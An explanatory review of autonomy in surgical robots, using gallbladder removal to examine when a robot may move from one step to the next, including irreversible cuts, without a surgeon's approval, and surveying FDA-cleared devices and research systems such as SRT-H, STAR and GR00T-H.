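# Surgical robots that proceed from step to step without a surgeon's approval: irreversible cuts and how safety could be shown

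## How operations divide into steps and how much robots in hospitals decide

A surgical robot is a machine with computer-controlled moving parts that hold, position or move a surgical instrument. Hospitals have used these robots since the 1990s. Most are teleoperated, which means the surgeon makes all the decisions. The surgeon sits at a console and moves two hand controls, and the robot reproduces those movements with small instruments inside the patient. Some laboratory robots can carry out a sequence of surgical steps and choose the next step themselves, but so far they have done this only on animal organs and tissue models.

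If such a robot ever operates on patients, someone will have to decide how often a surgeon must approve its actions. A surgeon could approve each step before the robot starts it, approve a plan once at the beginning, or only watch. The choice matters most for cuts, because a surgeon can move a badly placed camera but cannot undo a cut through a duct. Gallbladder removal is a good example because it is common, its order of steps is well settled, and one mistake can harm the patient for life.

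### Removing a gallbladder

The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile, a digestive fluid. Bile leaves the liver through the main bile duct, which runs down to the small intestine. A short tube, the cystic duct, connects the gallbladder to the side of the main duct, which is called the common hepatic duct above this junction and the common bile duct below it. The small cystic artery supplies the gallbladder with blood. People live well without a gallbladder, since bile can still flow from the liver to the intestine, but they do badly if the main bile duct doesn't work.

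The surgeon therefore has to divide the cystic duct and the cystic artery and leave the main duct alone. Most surgeons do this through a few small incisions, with a camera and long thin instruments, in roughly this order:

1. Expose the anatomy. One instrument pushes the top of the gallbladder up over the liver while another pulls its neck to the side. The surgeon then strips fat and membrane from the small triangle between the gallbladder's neck, the liver and the main bile duct.
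2. Identify the cystic duct and the cystic artery. Many surgeons look for three conditions, which together make up the "critical view of safety": the triangle is clear of fat and scar tissue, the lowest part of the gallbladder has come away from the liver, and exactly two structures run into the gallbladder.
3. Close and divide the two structures. On each, the surgeon typically places two clips on the side that stays in the body and one on the gallbladder's side, and cuts between them.
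4. Free the gallbladder from the underside of the liver, usually with an electrically heated instrument, and take it out through one of the incisions.

A step here is a part of the operation with its own goal, such as closing and dividing the cystic duct. This step consists of several tasks, which are single actions such as placing one clip. Between one step and the next, the surgeon decides that the first is complete and the next may begin. This decision, called step progression, is easy to overlook because the surgeon makes it without announcing it.

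In gallbladder removal, the hardest transition between steps is from identifying the cystic duct to clipping it. Placing the clip is simple, but knowing that the tube between its jaws is the cystic duct is much harder, because the main bile duct is often within a centimetre or two of where the clips go. Inflammation can stick the two ducts together. Strong upward traction on the gallbladder can also pull them into one line, so that the main duct looks like a continuation of the gallbladder's neck. A surgeon who mistakes the main duct for the cystic duct will clip and cut it, even if every movement is carried out correctly. This injury is rare but severe.

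### Four functions and six levels

Engineers and regulators needed a way to describe how much of this work a machine does. In 2017 the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body for electrical equipment, published IEC TR 60601-4-1, a technical report on medical machines with some autonomy. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) explains that the report describes autonomy through four functions: generating an "option" (a possible course of action), selecting it, executing it and monitoring it. A person or a machine has to perform each function.

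Placing a clip on the cystic duct involves four tasks. Generating options means finding places where the clip could go, such as close to the gallbladder or a little farther down, where the duct is narrower. Selecting means choosing one of them. Executing means moving the clip applier there, turning it so that its jaws span the duct, and squeezing. Monitoring means checking, during and after the squeeze, that the clip closes the whole width of the duct, has caught nothing behind it and does not slip. In teleoperation the surgeon does all four, and the robot only passes on the surgeon's movements.

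The functions apply to large options as well as small ones, which often makes descriptions of surgical robots hard to compare. "Put the clip here" is a small option, and "stop dissecting and start clipping" is a large one. A robot may select freely among small options while a person makes all the large choices. Wang, Bai and Ren (2026) propose this division in *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*. The surgeon would select every task. The robot would generate motion goals, monitor the tissue and carry out short movements, selecting among low-level options only within limits that a surgeon had approved beforehand. Wang and colleagues add that such robots cannot yet run an entire surgical workflow and for now handle single jobs, such as holding tissue under tension or stopping a bleed.

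Most of the literature combines the four functions into a single number from 0 to 5. The scale comes from a 2017 proposal by Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues, and *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (2026) still uses it as its framework. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) defines the levels most carefully, stating the roles of surgeon and machine at each one. The table summarizes these definitions, using the clip as an example.

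| Level | Name | Who does what | One clip on the cystic duct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The surgeon does everything, without a robot | The surgeon squeezes a hand-held clip applier |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement directly and continuously; the robot may filter tremor or resist some movements | The robot copies the surgeon's hand |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The surgeon selects a preprogrammed action and supplies the information for it; the robot executes and monitors it | The surgeon marks the spot and the robot places the clip |
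| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot proposes plans from the patient's own data; the surgeon picks or revises one; the robot carries it out | The robot proposes three spots and the surgeon chooses |
| 4 | High-level autonomy | The robot generates a plan and selects the best version; the surgeon approves it and supervises; the robot makes minor changes and may call for help | The robot settles on the spot, and after one approval goes on to the remaining clips and the cut |
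| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot plans, selects and acts without prior approval and copes with every adverse condition | The robot decides whether, where and when to clip |

Nagy and Haidegger call level 3 "supervised autonomy", but at levels 2 and 4, too, a robot acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The term is more useful in this broader sense. At levels 3 and 4, a surgeon approves a displayed plan before the robot carries it out, which is plan approval, but the definitions don't specify how much a plan contains. It might cover one clip or the whole operation. A robot that requests approval before every cut and one that requests it only once, at the start, could both meet the wording of level 4, though patients would have good reason to care about the difference.

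### What American regulators had cleared by 2023

Lee and colleagues applied their scale to surgical robots in the databases of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medical devices may be sold in the United States. They identified 49 distinct robots in 37,981 records from 2015 to 2023. Forty-two were at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3, and none at level 4 or 5.

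Lee and colleagues report that since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", on the ground that every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. That description did not fit even the seven machines above level 1, since a machine that mills bone while the surgeon watches is no longer under such control. As a safeguard, the surgeon using any of the seven reviews the automated action or plan and decides whether the robot should carry it out.

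Very little of this autonomy came from machine learning, in which software learns from examples. According to their FDA submissions, only two of the 49 robots had learned components, which did minor tasks such as steering the camera, measuring distances and matching the patient's position to a scan. The makers of three more robots advertised machine learning on their websites, although it did not appear in the FDA summaries. Clinical test data accompanied 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at level 3 but only 13 of the 42 at level 1.

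The count of 49 robots has several weaknesses. One researcher did all the screening, and the levels rest partly on the websites of manufacturers, who have reasons to make their products sound advanced. The levels also depend on the definitions that Lee and colleagues chose. The total is out of date and is best read as a snapshot of 2015–2023. MedTech Dive's *5 robotic surgery trends to watch in 2026* (2026) reports that Medtronic and CMR Surgical both won FDA authorisation for soft-tissue robots in December 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated the count, however. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review of August 2026, still takes its figures from Lee and colleagues and reports no level 4 or 5 device in clinical use. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of October 2026, cites the same 2015–2023 period.

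### Machines that remove tissue under an approved plan

The few machines above level 1 matter more here than those at level 1, because several already cut, drill or burn tissue without anyone holding the instrument. They show what regulators and surgeons have accepted so far, and under what conditions.

Bone milling is the oldest and clearest case. TSolution One, made by Think Surgical, mills bone for hip and knee replacements. Planning software uses a scan of the patient to design the cavity or surface that the implant needs. The surgeon validates the plan and then "registers" the anatomy by matching points on the real bone to the same points on the scan, so that the robot can locate the bone. The robot then mills the bone by itself while the surgeon watches the cutter and a monitor. Lee and colleagues place this robot at level 3. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted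 Implant Surgery* (2026) describes similar robots in dentistry, which drill the jaw for an implant according to a preoperative plan. With some of them, the clinician first brings the arm into the patient's mouth. Others move to the site by themselves once the clinician has defined the path in and out.

The AquaBeam system, from Procept BioRobotics, removes prostate tissue with a waterjet that produces no heat. The surgeon maps the tissue to be removed using images from a camera in the urethra and an ultrasound probe, and the robot then moves the jet through the mapped region. Lee and colleagues classify the system as level 2. Although the prostate is soft, unlike bone, the robot can still follow a surgeon's map because the imaging shows the target before the jet starts.

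ARTAS iX, from Venus Concept, harvests hair follicles for transplantation. According to the maker's description, which Lee and colleagues reproduce, its software tracks the characteristics of each follicle, adjusts for the patient's movements, keeps a record of past and future grafts and aligns the tool at the best angle for each one. Of the cleared machines, it comes closest to choosing its next action during a procedure. But it chooses among many near-identical targets and always does the same thing to them, and the patient loses only a hair or two if it chooses wrongly.

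The third machine at level 3 is iSR'obot Mona Lisa, a biopsy robot that proposes where to sample the prostate, lets the surgeon change the proposal, and positions the needle guide and the stopper.

The American count omits two further technologies that destroy tissue at least as independently as the systems it includes. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) describe both in *Surgery 4.0*. In laser surgery for short sight, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine. One laser then cuts a thin flap in the cornea and another reshapes the layer beneath, each following a programmed sequence. In stereotactic radiosurgery, a machine delivers a planned, destructive dose of radiation to a target inside the skull while the clinician supervises. Gumbs and colleagues concede that this autonomy is "programmed rather than learned", but they rightly insist that the machine performs the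 act that changes the tissue.

### The Monogram knee robot

Monogram Technologies, an American company, makes the boldest claim of autonomy for any surgical robot now in human trials. Its robot, mBôs, is built for total knee replacement, in which the surgeon saws off the worn surfaces of the thigh bone and shin bone and fits artificial ones. In the summer of 2025, Monogram announced that mBôs had completed the first "fully autonomous" saw-based robotic knee replacement on a patient, at the Krishna Shalby Hospital in Ahmedabad, India. According to MedTech Dive, a trade publication, the operation was part of a trial that will cover 102 knee replacements at several Indian sites, with three months of follow-up. Monogram's founder called the operation flawless, but this is a company's assessment of one patient, and the results of the other 101 operations will be much stronger evidence.

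Fierce Biotech's *Zimmer Biomet inks $177M deal for Monogram and its hands-free orthopedic robot* explains that the system uses CT scans to help plan the bone cuts in advance and sets boundaries for the saw to protect the joint's soft tissue. In the autonomous version, a foot pedal operates the cutting. So the cuts are fixed before the saw starts, and a person still controls the pedal. Under the definitions of Lee and colleagues, that is probably level 3 and certainly not level 5, which the phrase "fully autonomous" suggests.

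The FDA clearance that Monogram obtained in March 2025 covers only a semi-autonomous version. Zimmer Biomet (2025), a large maker of artificial joints, completed its purchase of Monogram that October. ORTHOWORLD's *Zimmer Biomet Completes Acquisition of Monogram Technologies* gave early 2027 as the expected date for selling the semi-autonomous version with Zimmer Biomet's implants. In February Zimmer Biomet (2026) said that a "surgeon-guided, fully autonomous" version was still in clinical trials. In November Zimmer Biomet (2026) announced "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy", in which machines carry out defined surgical tasks from the surgeon's plan and under the surgeon's oversight. The company notes in a footnote that the name refers to an aspirational framework and that no such product exists.

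### Carrying out a plan and choosing a step

With all the cutting machines in the last two sections, the surgeon can see what the tool is going to do before it touches tissue, a shared feature that the level numbers do not reflect. The screen shows the planned surface of the thigh bone or the map of the prostate. The surgeon's approval then covers every cut that follows, apart from small corrections for movement.

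This works because the anatomy stays still or the machine can follow it when it moves. A bone keeps its shape between the scan and the cut, so if the leg moves, a tracking system can move the plan with the bone. The skull holds the brain nearly still for radiosurgery, and docking holds the eye still.

A gallbladder is not stable in this way. A scan before the operation may show the ducts, but the operation begins by pulling them into a different position and stripping away what surrounds them. Where the first clip should go depends on what the dissection uncovers and on how hard an instrument is pulling at that moment. A surgeon could approve a plan at the start that reads "expose the duct, identify it, clip it three times, cut it", but this would approve only the intended steps. During the operation, someone or something would still have to judge whether the exposure is good enough and whether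 this tube is the cystic duct, and those are the decisions that protect the patient.

People use the term "autonomous surgery" for two quite different things. One is carrying out an approved plan on anatomy that stays still, and the other is deciding during the operation what to do next. Evidence that machines do the first safely applies to part of the second, since a robot that chooses its own steps must also place its clips accurately. It hardly applies to judging when to clip. For example, twenty years of excellent results from a bone mill would not show whether a machine can recognise a cystic duct.

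Several authors have recognized that a single number cannot express this difference. Nagy and Haidegger add two scales to the level of autonomy, one for the environment and one for the task. The environment scale runs from training toys (1) through realistic settings that are rigid, such as bone (3), or soft (4), to living tissue that moves and changes its shape and connections during surgery (5). The task scale measures how much understanding a task requires. Removing dead tissue requires at most perception of the scene (3), suturing requires comprehension of it (4), and stopping an acute bleed requires anatomical knowledge and a prediction of what will happen next (5). On these scales, a knee robot works at environment level 3. Clipping the cystic duct in a living patient is at environment level 5, and if the task includes deciding that the duct is ready, it is also near the top of the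 task scale. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) similarly recommends reporting separately what a robot can execute, what its software can recommend, how far the workflow can proceed without continuous human input, and who approves high-risk actions. Lee and colleagues warn that their own levels do not fully measure risk, which depends on the procedure.

Research on cutting bone shows that the distinction is not always clear. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ArthroCut* that commercial knee robots mostly follow preplanned cuts and can adapt little when something changes during surgery. Their own experimental system is a large vision-and-language model, retrained on recordings from 21 knee replacements, that uses images of the scene to generate commands to move, align and cut. A filter blocks some unsafe sequences, such as a cut before a valid alignment. In seven bench trials on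 an artificial knee, the system reached an average success rate of 86% over the six standard bone cuts. The model generates its next action from sensor data, so in one sense it decides as it goes. But Lu and colleagues scored success by how closely the finished surfaces matched the six planes set in the plan. The model had to work out how to reach those planes but did not have to assess whether they were the right ones.

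### Does laser eye surgery already operate at level 4?

Gumbs and colleagues say that it does, and use the example to argue that surgery accepted high autonomy long ago without naming it. Lee and colleagues found no cleared robot at level 4. If both are right, the claim that choosing a step is new seems doubtful, because level 4 is supposed to be the level at which a robot chooses steps for itself.

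The conflict comes partly from the review's scope. Lee and colleagues counted only machines that move a surgical instrument capable of entering the body through the skin or a natural opening. They left out robots for radiotherapy and focused ultrasound because these need no incision, and a laser beam steered onto the cornea fits the definition poorly. They searched two FDA databases of low- to moderate-risk devices, and a general device register for records containing forms of the word "robot". Lasers that reshape the cornea reached the American market by the separate route for high-risk devices, and their makers do not usually call them robots, so the review was unlikely to find them at any level of autonomy.

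The remaining differences in grading come from definitions. Bone milling shows this better than the laser does, because the sources grade nearly the same act. A robot removes bone by itself, following a plan, under supervision. The review of dental implant robots calls this level 2, Lee and colleagues call it level 3, and Gumbs and colleagues call it level 4. All three use similar six-level scales and agree on what the machines do. The dental review assigns level 2 because the robot executes a predefined task. Lee and colleagues give credit for the planning software, which generates a proposal from the patient's scan, but stop at level 3 because the surgeon makes the final choice of plan. Gumbs and colleagues assign level 4 because the machine performs the act on the tissue.

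Lee and colleagues' criterion is better for this question because it depends on who selects what the machine does. It puts the laser at a lower level. If the surgeon sets the parameters, the laser is carrying out a preprogrammed action, which is level 2. If its software computes the pattern from measurements of the patient's eye and the surgeon accepts or changes it, the laser reaches level 3. Gumbs and colleagues rate the cardiac pacemaker even higher than the laser, at level 5 "in all but name", because it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician present. The pacemaker makes decisions in a truer sense than the laser does, but it decides only when to give the heart a small electrical pulse, within settings that a doctor has programmed, and it removes no tissue.

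In laser eye surgery, the surgeon decides when to move from one step to the next. After the first laser cuts the flap, the surgeon lifts the flap by hand, inspects the tissue underneath, and only then lets the second laser start. A robot that removed gallbladders without approval of each step would have to make a similar decision itself, after finishing the dissection and before placing the first clip.

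## Research robots that choose their own next step

No published robot seems to decide yet when a gallbladder has been dissected well enough for its duct and artery to be cut. The closest is a system from Johns Hopkins and Stanford, which Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *SRT-H*. People do the dissection and judge when it is good enough. The robot then closes and cuts the cystic duct and cystic artery of a pig's gallbladder, working through 17 tasks and making the 16 transitions between them without a surgeon's approval. It completed all 17 tasks on each of the eight gallbladders in its test, which were ex vivo, meaning they came from dead pigs and lay on a laboratory bench.

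### How SRT-H works

SRT-H stands for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most large language models. SRT-H runs on a research version of the da Vinci, a teleoperated robot. Hospitals own thousands of da Vinci robots. SRT-H replaces the surgeon at the console with two policies, which are functions that turn observations, such as camera images, into actions or instructions.

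The high-level policy receives the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera that films the operation, and produces three outputs:

- a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube"
- a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me"
- a correction flag, which is either true or false

The low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if the flag is true and the task instruction otherwise. It combines that one-sentence instruction with images from the endoscope and from two small cameras near the instrument tips to compute roughly the next two seconds of movement. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the high-level policy produces new outputs every three seconds.

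Because the two policies are linked by instructions in ordinary English, a person can intervene by speaking. The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025) mentions spoken commands such as "grab the gallbladder head" and corrections such as "move the left arm a bit to the left". A supervisor could also use the instructions between the policies to follow what the robot is about to attempt, though "cut left tube" doesn't indicate how strong the grounds for cutting are.

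### Learning from demonstrations and from staged mistakes

Both policies come from imitation learning. People operate the robot by hand while a computer records the images and movements. Training adjusts the network until it produces similar movements from the same images, so programmers don't specify what a duct is or how to approach one.

A well-known weakness of the method is that if people demonstrate only good technique, the recordings contain only situations that good technique leads to. A robot that drifts a few millimetres off course then receives images unlike any in its training, responds badly, and drifts further. To address this, Kim and colleagues had a demonstrator deliberately put the instruments in a bad position, for example beside the gallbladder after a missed grasp, then recover and finish the task. In training, the correction flag was true for these recovery demonstrations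 and false for the ordinary ones.

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting collection of 13,188 ordinary demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries, about 20 hours in all, recorded on 34 pig gallbladders. Other accounts put the number used for training closer to 16,000. A surgical resident trained the two research assistants who gave the demonstrations, neither of whom had a clinical job. One of them worked on 31 of the 34 organs, so the robot largely imitates that person's technique. News reports wrongly said that it learned from videos of university surgeons.

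The recordings contain very few real cuts. An organ has only one cystic duct, and the team wanted dozens of demonstrations from each organ, so the demonstrators used clips that could not lock and placed the scissors around the tube without closing them. They cut tissue only in the last repetition of each cutting task, about two cuts per organ and fewer than 70 in the whole collection. For the other repetitions, Hansen and colleagues added the closing of the blades afterwards by extending the recorded jaw angle in a straight line to zero. This was a sensible way to save tissue, but it meant that the robot had thousands of examples of how to approach a cut and only a few dozen in which the blades cut tissue.

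### Seventeen tasks on eight gallbladders

First, a forceps grips the neck of the gallbladder and pulls it aside to spread the two tubes apart. The robot then puts the usual three clips on the left tube, returning to its starting position after each one so that a person can reload or change the instrument. It cuts the left tube and returns again, then does the same on the right tube, for a total of one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns.

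Over eight organs this comes to 48 clips and 16 cuts, all successful. ZME Science, a popular science site, reports an average of six self-corrections per operation, so the robot made small errors about as often as it placed clips. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved its instruments along a shorter, smoother path but took nearly 41% longer. For that comparison, the surgeon and robot made the movements without clipping or cutting, so that both could work on the same organs.

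*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* also reports that the high-level policy predicted the right task instruction 97% of the time, the right flag 95% of the time, and the right corrective instruction, out of 18 possible kinds of movement, 70% of the time. At one prediction every three seconds, five minutes of operating would contain a hundred flags, of which about five would be wrong. The robot still succeeded on all eight organs because a wrong flag usually causes only a delay. The robot makes an unnecessary sideways movement, or continues with a poor approach for another three seconds, and the next prediction corrects the error.

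Kim and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by removing one at a time. One version had no corrective instructions, another had no cameras on the instruments, a third skipped the extra training in which people corrected the high-level policy while the robot was running, and a fourth used a single network instead of two. They compared the versions on success, duration and ability to recover, and concluded that the two-level design makes the robot better at getting out of bad positions. In another trial they coloured the tissue with red dye to imitate blood, and the robot still performed well although it had never trained on tissue that looked like this. This was a fair test of whether the policy can handle an unfamiliar colour, but real bleeding also wells up, hides the tubes and gets worse until someone stops it.

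### The work that people did

Krieger, the Johns Hopkins engineer who led the project, told the American radio programme Science Friday that the eight operations needed no interventions. This is true in the sense that nobody took over the controls, but people still did a good deal, much of it before the robot started.

The organs arrived undissected, so for the recordings people used forceps to clear the triangle beside the gallbladder's neck until they had the critical view of safety. They then discarded about 10% of the organs because the anatomy was abnormal, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct. Hansen and colleagues describe this screening for the training collection. It seems likely that the eight test organs were screened too, in which case the robot was neither trained nor tested on the abnormal anatomy that makes surgeons hesitate.

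A third arm held the gallbladder still and almost upright, a rack supported it from below, and the camera did not move. A clamp closed the far end of the cystic duct to keep bile from running out, which suggests that the duct ended in a free opening and no longer joined the main bile duct. If so, the robot could not have made the worst mistake in gallbladder surgery, cutting the main bile duct, because that duct was not there.

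The instructions also refer to a "left tube" and a "right tube". With the organ held in a standard position, the left one is typically the cystic duct and the right one the artery. The robot therefore had to find the tube on the left but didn't have to identify it as the duct. People had already determined which tube was which by preparing and positioning the organ and excluding organs that didn't fit this pattern.

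During the operation, the robot paused for a person to load each new clip and to swap the clip applier for the scissors and back. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reasonably calls this routine help, the kind a surgical nurse gives. But it put a person next to the instruments before almost every clip and before both cuts, and someone about to fit the scissors would almost certainly see whether the tube had three clips on it. These people had an opportunity to object, though nobody has suggested that they were secretly approving the steps. A robot that changed its own tools would remove that opportunity.

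In a later project, *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies for two separate tasks, picking up a needle and cutting the clipped tube. They included some of the excluded anatomy by testing the cutting on some organs in which the duct and artery had changed places or were not fully dissected. To train the cutting, they added ordinary surgical video to demonstrations on an artificial gallbladder. The video shows what real tissue looks like but doesn't record the robot's movements, so software had to estimate them from the images, with an average error of 9.5 mm for the scissors. Despite these errors, the added video made the policies substantially better on real tissue. The cut is easier than it sounds, though, because whoever placed the three clips that mark the tube has already identified it, and whoever starts the policy has decided that it is time to cut.

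### When the clip applier went for both tubes

One video published with *SRT-H* shows the clip applier heading for both tubes at once. The high-level policy then corrects the movement, and the clip goes onto only one tube.

Given how the system works, the low-level policy was presumably following an instruction to clip one of the tubes when it steered the open jaws toward both. Within three seconds, the high-level policy would have processed new images. These probably looked more like the staged mistakes in its training than a normal approach, so the flag would have changed to true and the low-level policy would have received an instruction to move the arm in some direction. Once the jaws were clear of the second tube, the flag would have returned to false and the robot tried again.

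The correction is impressive because no one programmed a rule against clipping two things together. But it was possible only because the jaws were still open when the new prediction came. If they had closed a second earlier, the same prediction would have been accurate but too late to prevent a misplaced clip, although a surgeon can sometimes remove one.

A late correction is far worse when the robot is using scissors. The robot makes its first cut after putting three clips on the left tube, the duct, and before putting any on the right tube, the artery. If the blades closed around both tubes, they would cut the duct between its clips, as intended, but also cut the unclipped artery. This would count as one failed trial on the laboratory bench, but in a living patient the artery would bleed immediately, probably over the area the camera needs to see, and the correction "move the right gripper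 away from me" would no longer help.

The developers write that they want systems that can recover from "small, non-critical mistakes". When the presenter of Science Friday asked whether the robot could correct itself before doing something really bad, Krieger gave the example of a clip applier that misses the artery on its first try. For anything worse, he pointed to the supervising surgeon, who could stop the robot and take over. But a supervisor, like the high-level policy, can interrupt a bad approach only before the cut happens.

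### How a learned policy decides that a task is complete

Each recording used to train SRT-H is labeled with one task, and the high-level policy predicts which label best fits the latest images. A task ends when that prediction changes, and there is no explicit rule such as "if the clip is closed, go back". After the applier has squeezed a clip onto the tube, the scene begins to look like the recordings labeled as a return, so the policy predicts that task and the robot moves back.

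The robot moves to the next step when its images resemble those of a finished step. This avoids the need to define success, which is hard to do well, but it also means that the robot doesn't directly test whether the step succeeded. A clip that spans only two thirds of a duct can look very much like one that spans all of it, particularly from the front, so the robot could move on after an incomplete clipping.

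The policy also has to track its progress through the procedure. The return movements after the first, second and third clips are identical, and five images cover only a short time, so the policy presumably counts the clips visible on the tube. If a fold of tissue hides one, the robot might place a fourth, which does little harm. If the policy mistakes a glint on wet tissue for a clip, the robot might cut too early. Kim and colleagues do not report either error, and neither is very likely on a clean organ in a fixed position.

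The next step is harder to identify in real operations. In *Open-H-Embodiment*, Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a large shared collection of recordings from medical robots, including hundreds of hours of operations on patients. They point out that a single image from such an operation often doesn't settle what should happen next, since that depends on what has happened so far, the patient's history and the surgeon's preferences. They also trained a video model to label the phases of gallbladder removals, and its labels matched those made by people about 65% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the 97% for SRT-H, because the labels differ and the video model wasn't built to control a robot, but it suggests that much of the 97% comes from a tidy scene with a fixed order of events.

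A group in Dresden builds the decision into the robot's movements. Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, trained an assistant that takes hold of a piece of bowel where the surgeon points, waits until the surgeon has gripped the other end, pulls the bowel straight and then keeps it taut. They divide the job into five phases, counting the initial wait. A classifier estimates from the images how probable each phase is, and five small networks, one per phase, each propose a movement. The robot carries out the average of the five proposals, weighted by the probabilities:

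movement = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + p₃m₃ + p₄m₄ + p₅m₅

If the classifier gives 80% to holding still and 20% to pulling, the arm pulls at about a fifth of the normal rate. The pull gets stronger as evidence builds up that the surgeon has gripped the bowel. The robot never decides at a single instant to start pulling, so the surgeon has no decision to approve. This works well for stretching bowel, because a slight pull is possible and mostly harmless. It would not work for scissors, because even a partial cut cannot be undone.

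Mazza and colleagues' comparison shows how badly progression can go wrong when a model isn't trained for it. π0.5, a large general-purpose robot model, often began to pull before it had secured its grasp, or acted before the surgeon was ready. It completed none of 20 attempts on a phantom, an artificial model of the abdomen. A much smaller network completed 10 without the phase classifier and 17 with it. When the team replaced the artificial bowel with pig bowel, the network with the classifier completed 12 of 15 attempts without further training. In two of the three failures, the robot recognised the phase correctly but gripped two loops of bowel at once and pulled. This is similar to the error in the SRT-H video, except that here nothing corrected it.

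### Written rules: the STAR robot

Krieger's earlier robot, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), was designed the opposite way. In 2022 it sewed together two ends of bowel inside a live pig through small incisions. It used a state machine, a written list of situations the robot can be in, with a condition for leaving each one. Imaging located fluorescent markers on the tissue, software planned the stitch positions on a three-dimensional model, and the robot went from stitch to stitch as the conditions were met.

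An inspector can read a state machine. If it contains the condition "do not continue until the thread is tight", the inspector can confirm that it is there, examine the sensor behind it, and try to make it fail. The high-level policy of SRT-H has no written conditions to check, so an inspector has only its millions of numbers and a record of how it has behaved. But written rules require someone to foresee every situation, which is why STAR needed marked tissue, tightly controlled surroundings and a plan fixed in advance.

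In its report on SRT-H, The Robot Report quotes Krieger comparing STAR to a car that follows a carefully mapped route, and SRT-H to one that can drive on any road in any condition. The comparison fits STAR but overstates what SRT-H has shown. SRT-H, the learned system, is more flexible, but it worked on organs with two cleanly separated tubes. These were easier conditions than the breathing and bleeding that STAR, the older system, dealt with in a living animal. SRT-H has not yet operated in one.

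### GR00T-H and long sequences of suturing

Kim and colleagues trained SRT-H for one step of one operation. Nelson and colleagues, a collaboration of more than 50 institutions that includes NVIDIA and much of the SRT-H team, tried a broader approach in April 2026. Their vision-language-action model, GR00T-H, is one large network that takes in images and a written instruction and outputs movements. NVIDIA had already trained it on general robot data. The collaboration trained it further on 601 hours of recordings from real surgical robots, then on a smaller dataset for each test.

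The main test used a suturing benchmark, *SutureBot* (2025), in which a robot closes a wound in a silicone pad. Its designers paired each model they tried with a separate policy that predicts the next task, much as in SRT-H. Nelson and colleagues divided the work into five tasks: picking up the needle, handing it from one instrument to the other, driving it through the pad, pulling it out and tying the knot. Each model had 20 attempts and had to start each task from wherever the previous one ended.

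GR00T-H completed the first two tasks in all 20 attempts. Twelve attempts got past the third task, and five (25%) reached the end. Three other models, including the one GR00T-H was made from, never reached the end. Two of them had each failed in 16 of 20 attempts by the time the needle was through the pad, and the third had failed in 19.

In the second result, GR00T-H reached an average success rate of 64% over a sequence of 29 tasks on pork belly with the skin on. The researchers tested each task separately, ten times, and a person decided which task the robot should try. No attempt ran from the first task to the last, so the 64% doesn't measure how much of the sequence the robot can complete, how often it can finish, or whether it can move from one step to the next on its own.

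Success rates also varied widely between tasks. GR00T-H succeeded in all ten attempts at each of three knot-tying tasks and almost never dropped the needle when passing it. It opened the wound in four attempts out of ten. It was worst at cutting the thread, with two successes in ten on one cut and three in ten on the other. If the two cuts were independent, it would get both right about 6% of the time, before counting failures in the other 27 tasks. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the quick, precise motion of cutting is to blame. A miss did no damage because the robot was only cutting thread, but cutting was the one irreversible action in the sequence and also the least reliable.

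SRT-H's perfect score and GR00T-H's 25% don't show that the older system is better, because suturing is harder than clipping. A needle can turn in the jaws and the thread moves unpredictably, while a clip applier has to reach a tube and squeeze. SRT-H also had about 20 hours of demonstrations of its one step, compared with about six for the suturing benchmark. The difference does show that a good result on one procedure is weak evidence of how well a robot will do on another. Nelson and colleagues say their completion rates are well below what reliable autonomy would need, and that GR00T-H can't detect torn tissue, a broken instrument or a patient who moves.

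### Tests in living animals

Several learned systems have now worked in living animals, though each has left out some part of the problem. In the same issue of *Science Robotics* as the SRT-H paper, Yonghao Long and colleagues in Hong Kong described "generalized task autonomy", an attempt to train one kind of system for many surgical tasks. Systems of this kind have performed tasks in live animals such as holding tissue aside and packing gauze. These are useful jobs for an assistant, and a surgeon can undo them by letting go of the tissue or removing the gauze.

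*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* covers complete operations in living subjects. The software tracks the phase, the step and the surgeon's current action from beginning to end, as a robot that chose its own steps would need to do. It uses this information only to keep a good view for the surgeon. If it misidentifies the phase, the surgeon briefly gets a poor view.

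Mazza and colleagues also tried their bowel assistant in live pigs. They show two successful runs but give no success rate. In other runs the robot failed to grasp the bowel, apparently because it could not judge depth well enough. This is perhaps the closest a learned system has come to choosing when to move on inside a living body, but the robot only moves between tasks within the single job of holding tissue, and for most of these transitions it waits for the surgeon to make a movement.

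The humanoid robots that removed pig gallbladders in July 2026 don't belong in this group, because people teleoperated them.

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a learned policy for removing the appendix, tested in live rabbits. The policy learned from a surgeon who operated with hand-held instruments carrying sensors, so the demonstrations needed no robot. It controlled an electrosurgical instrument, which cuts and seals tissue with electric current. In one day it ran on four rabbits and completed the operation in three. In each of those three, it had control for 15 to 34 seconds and fired the current for three to five seconds, apparently the first time a learned policy had done so in a living animal. In the fourth, the surgeon handed over one robot arm with its joints near their limits, and a safety limit stopped the robot before any command from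 the policy reached the tissue.

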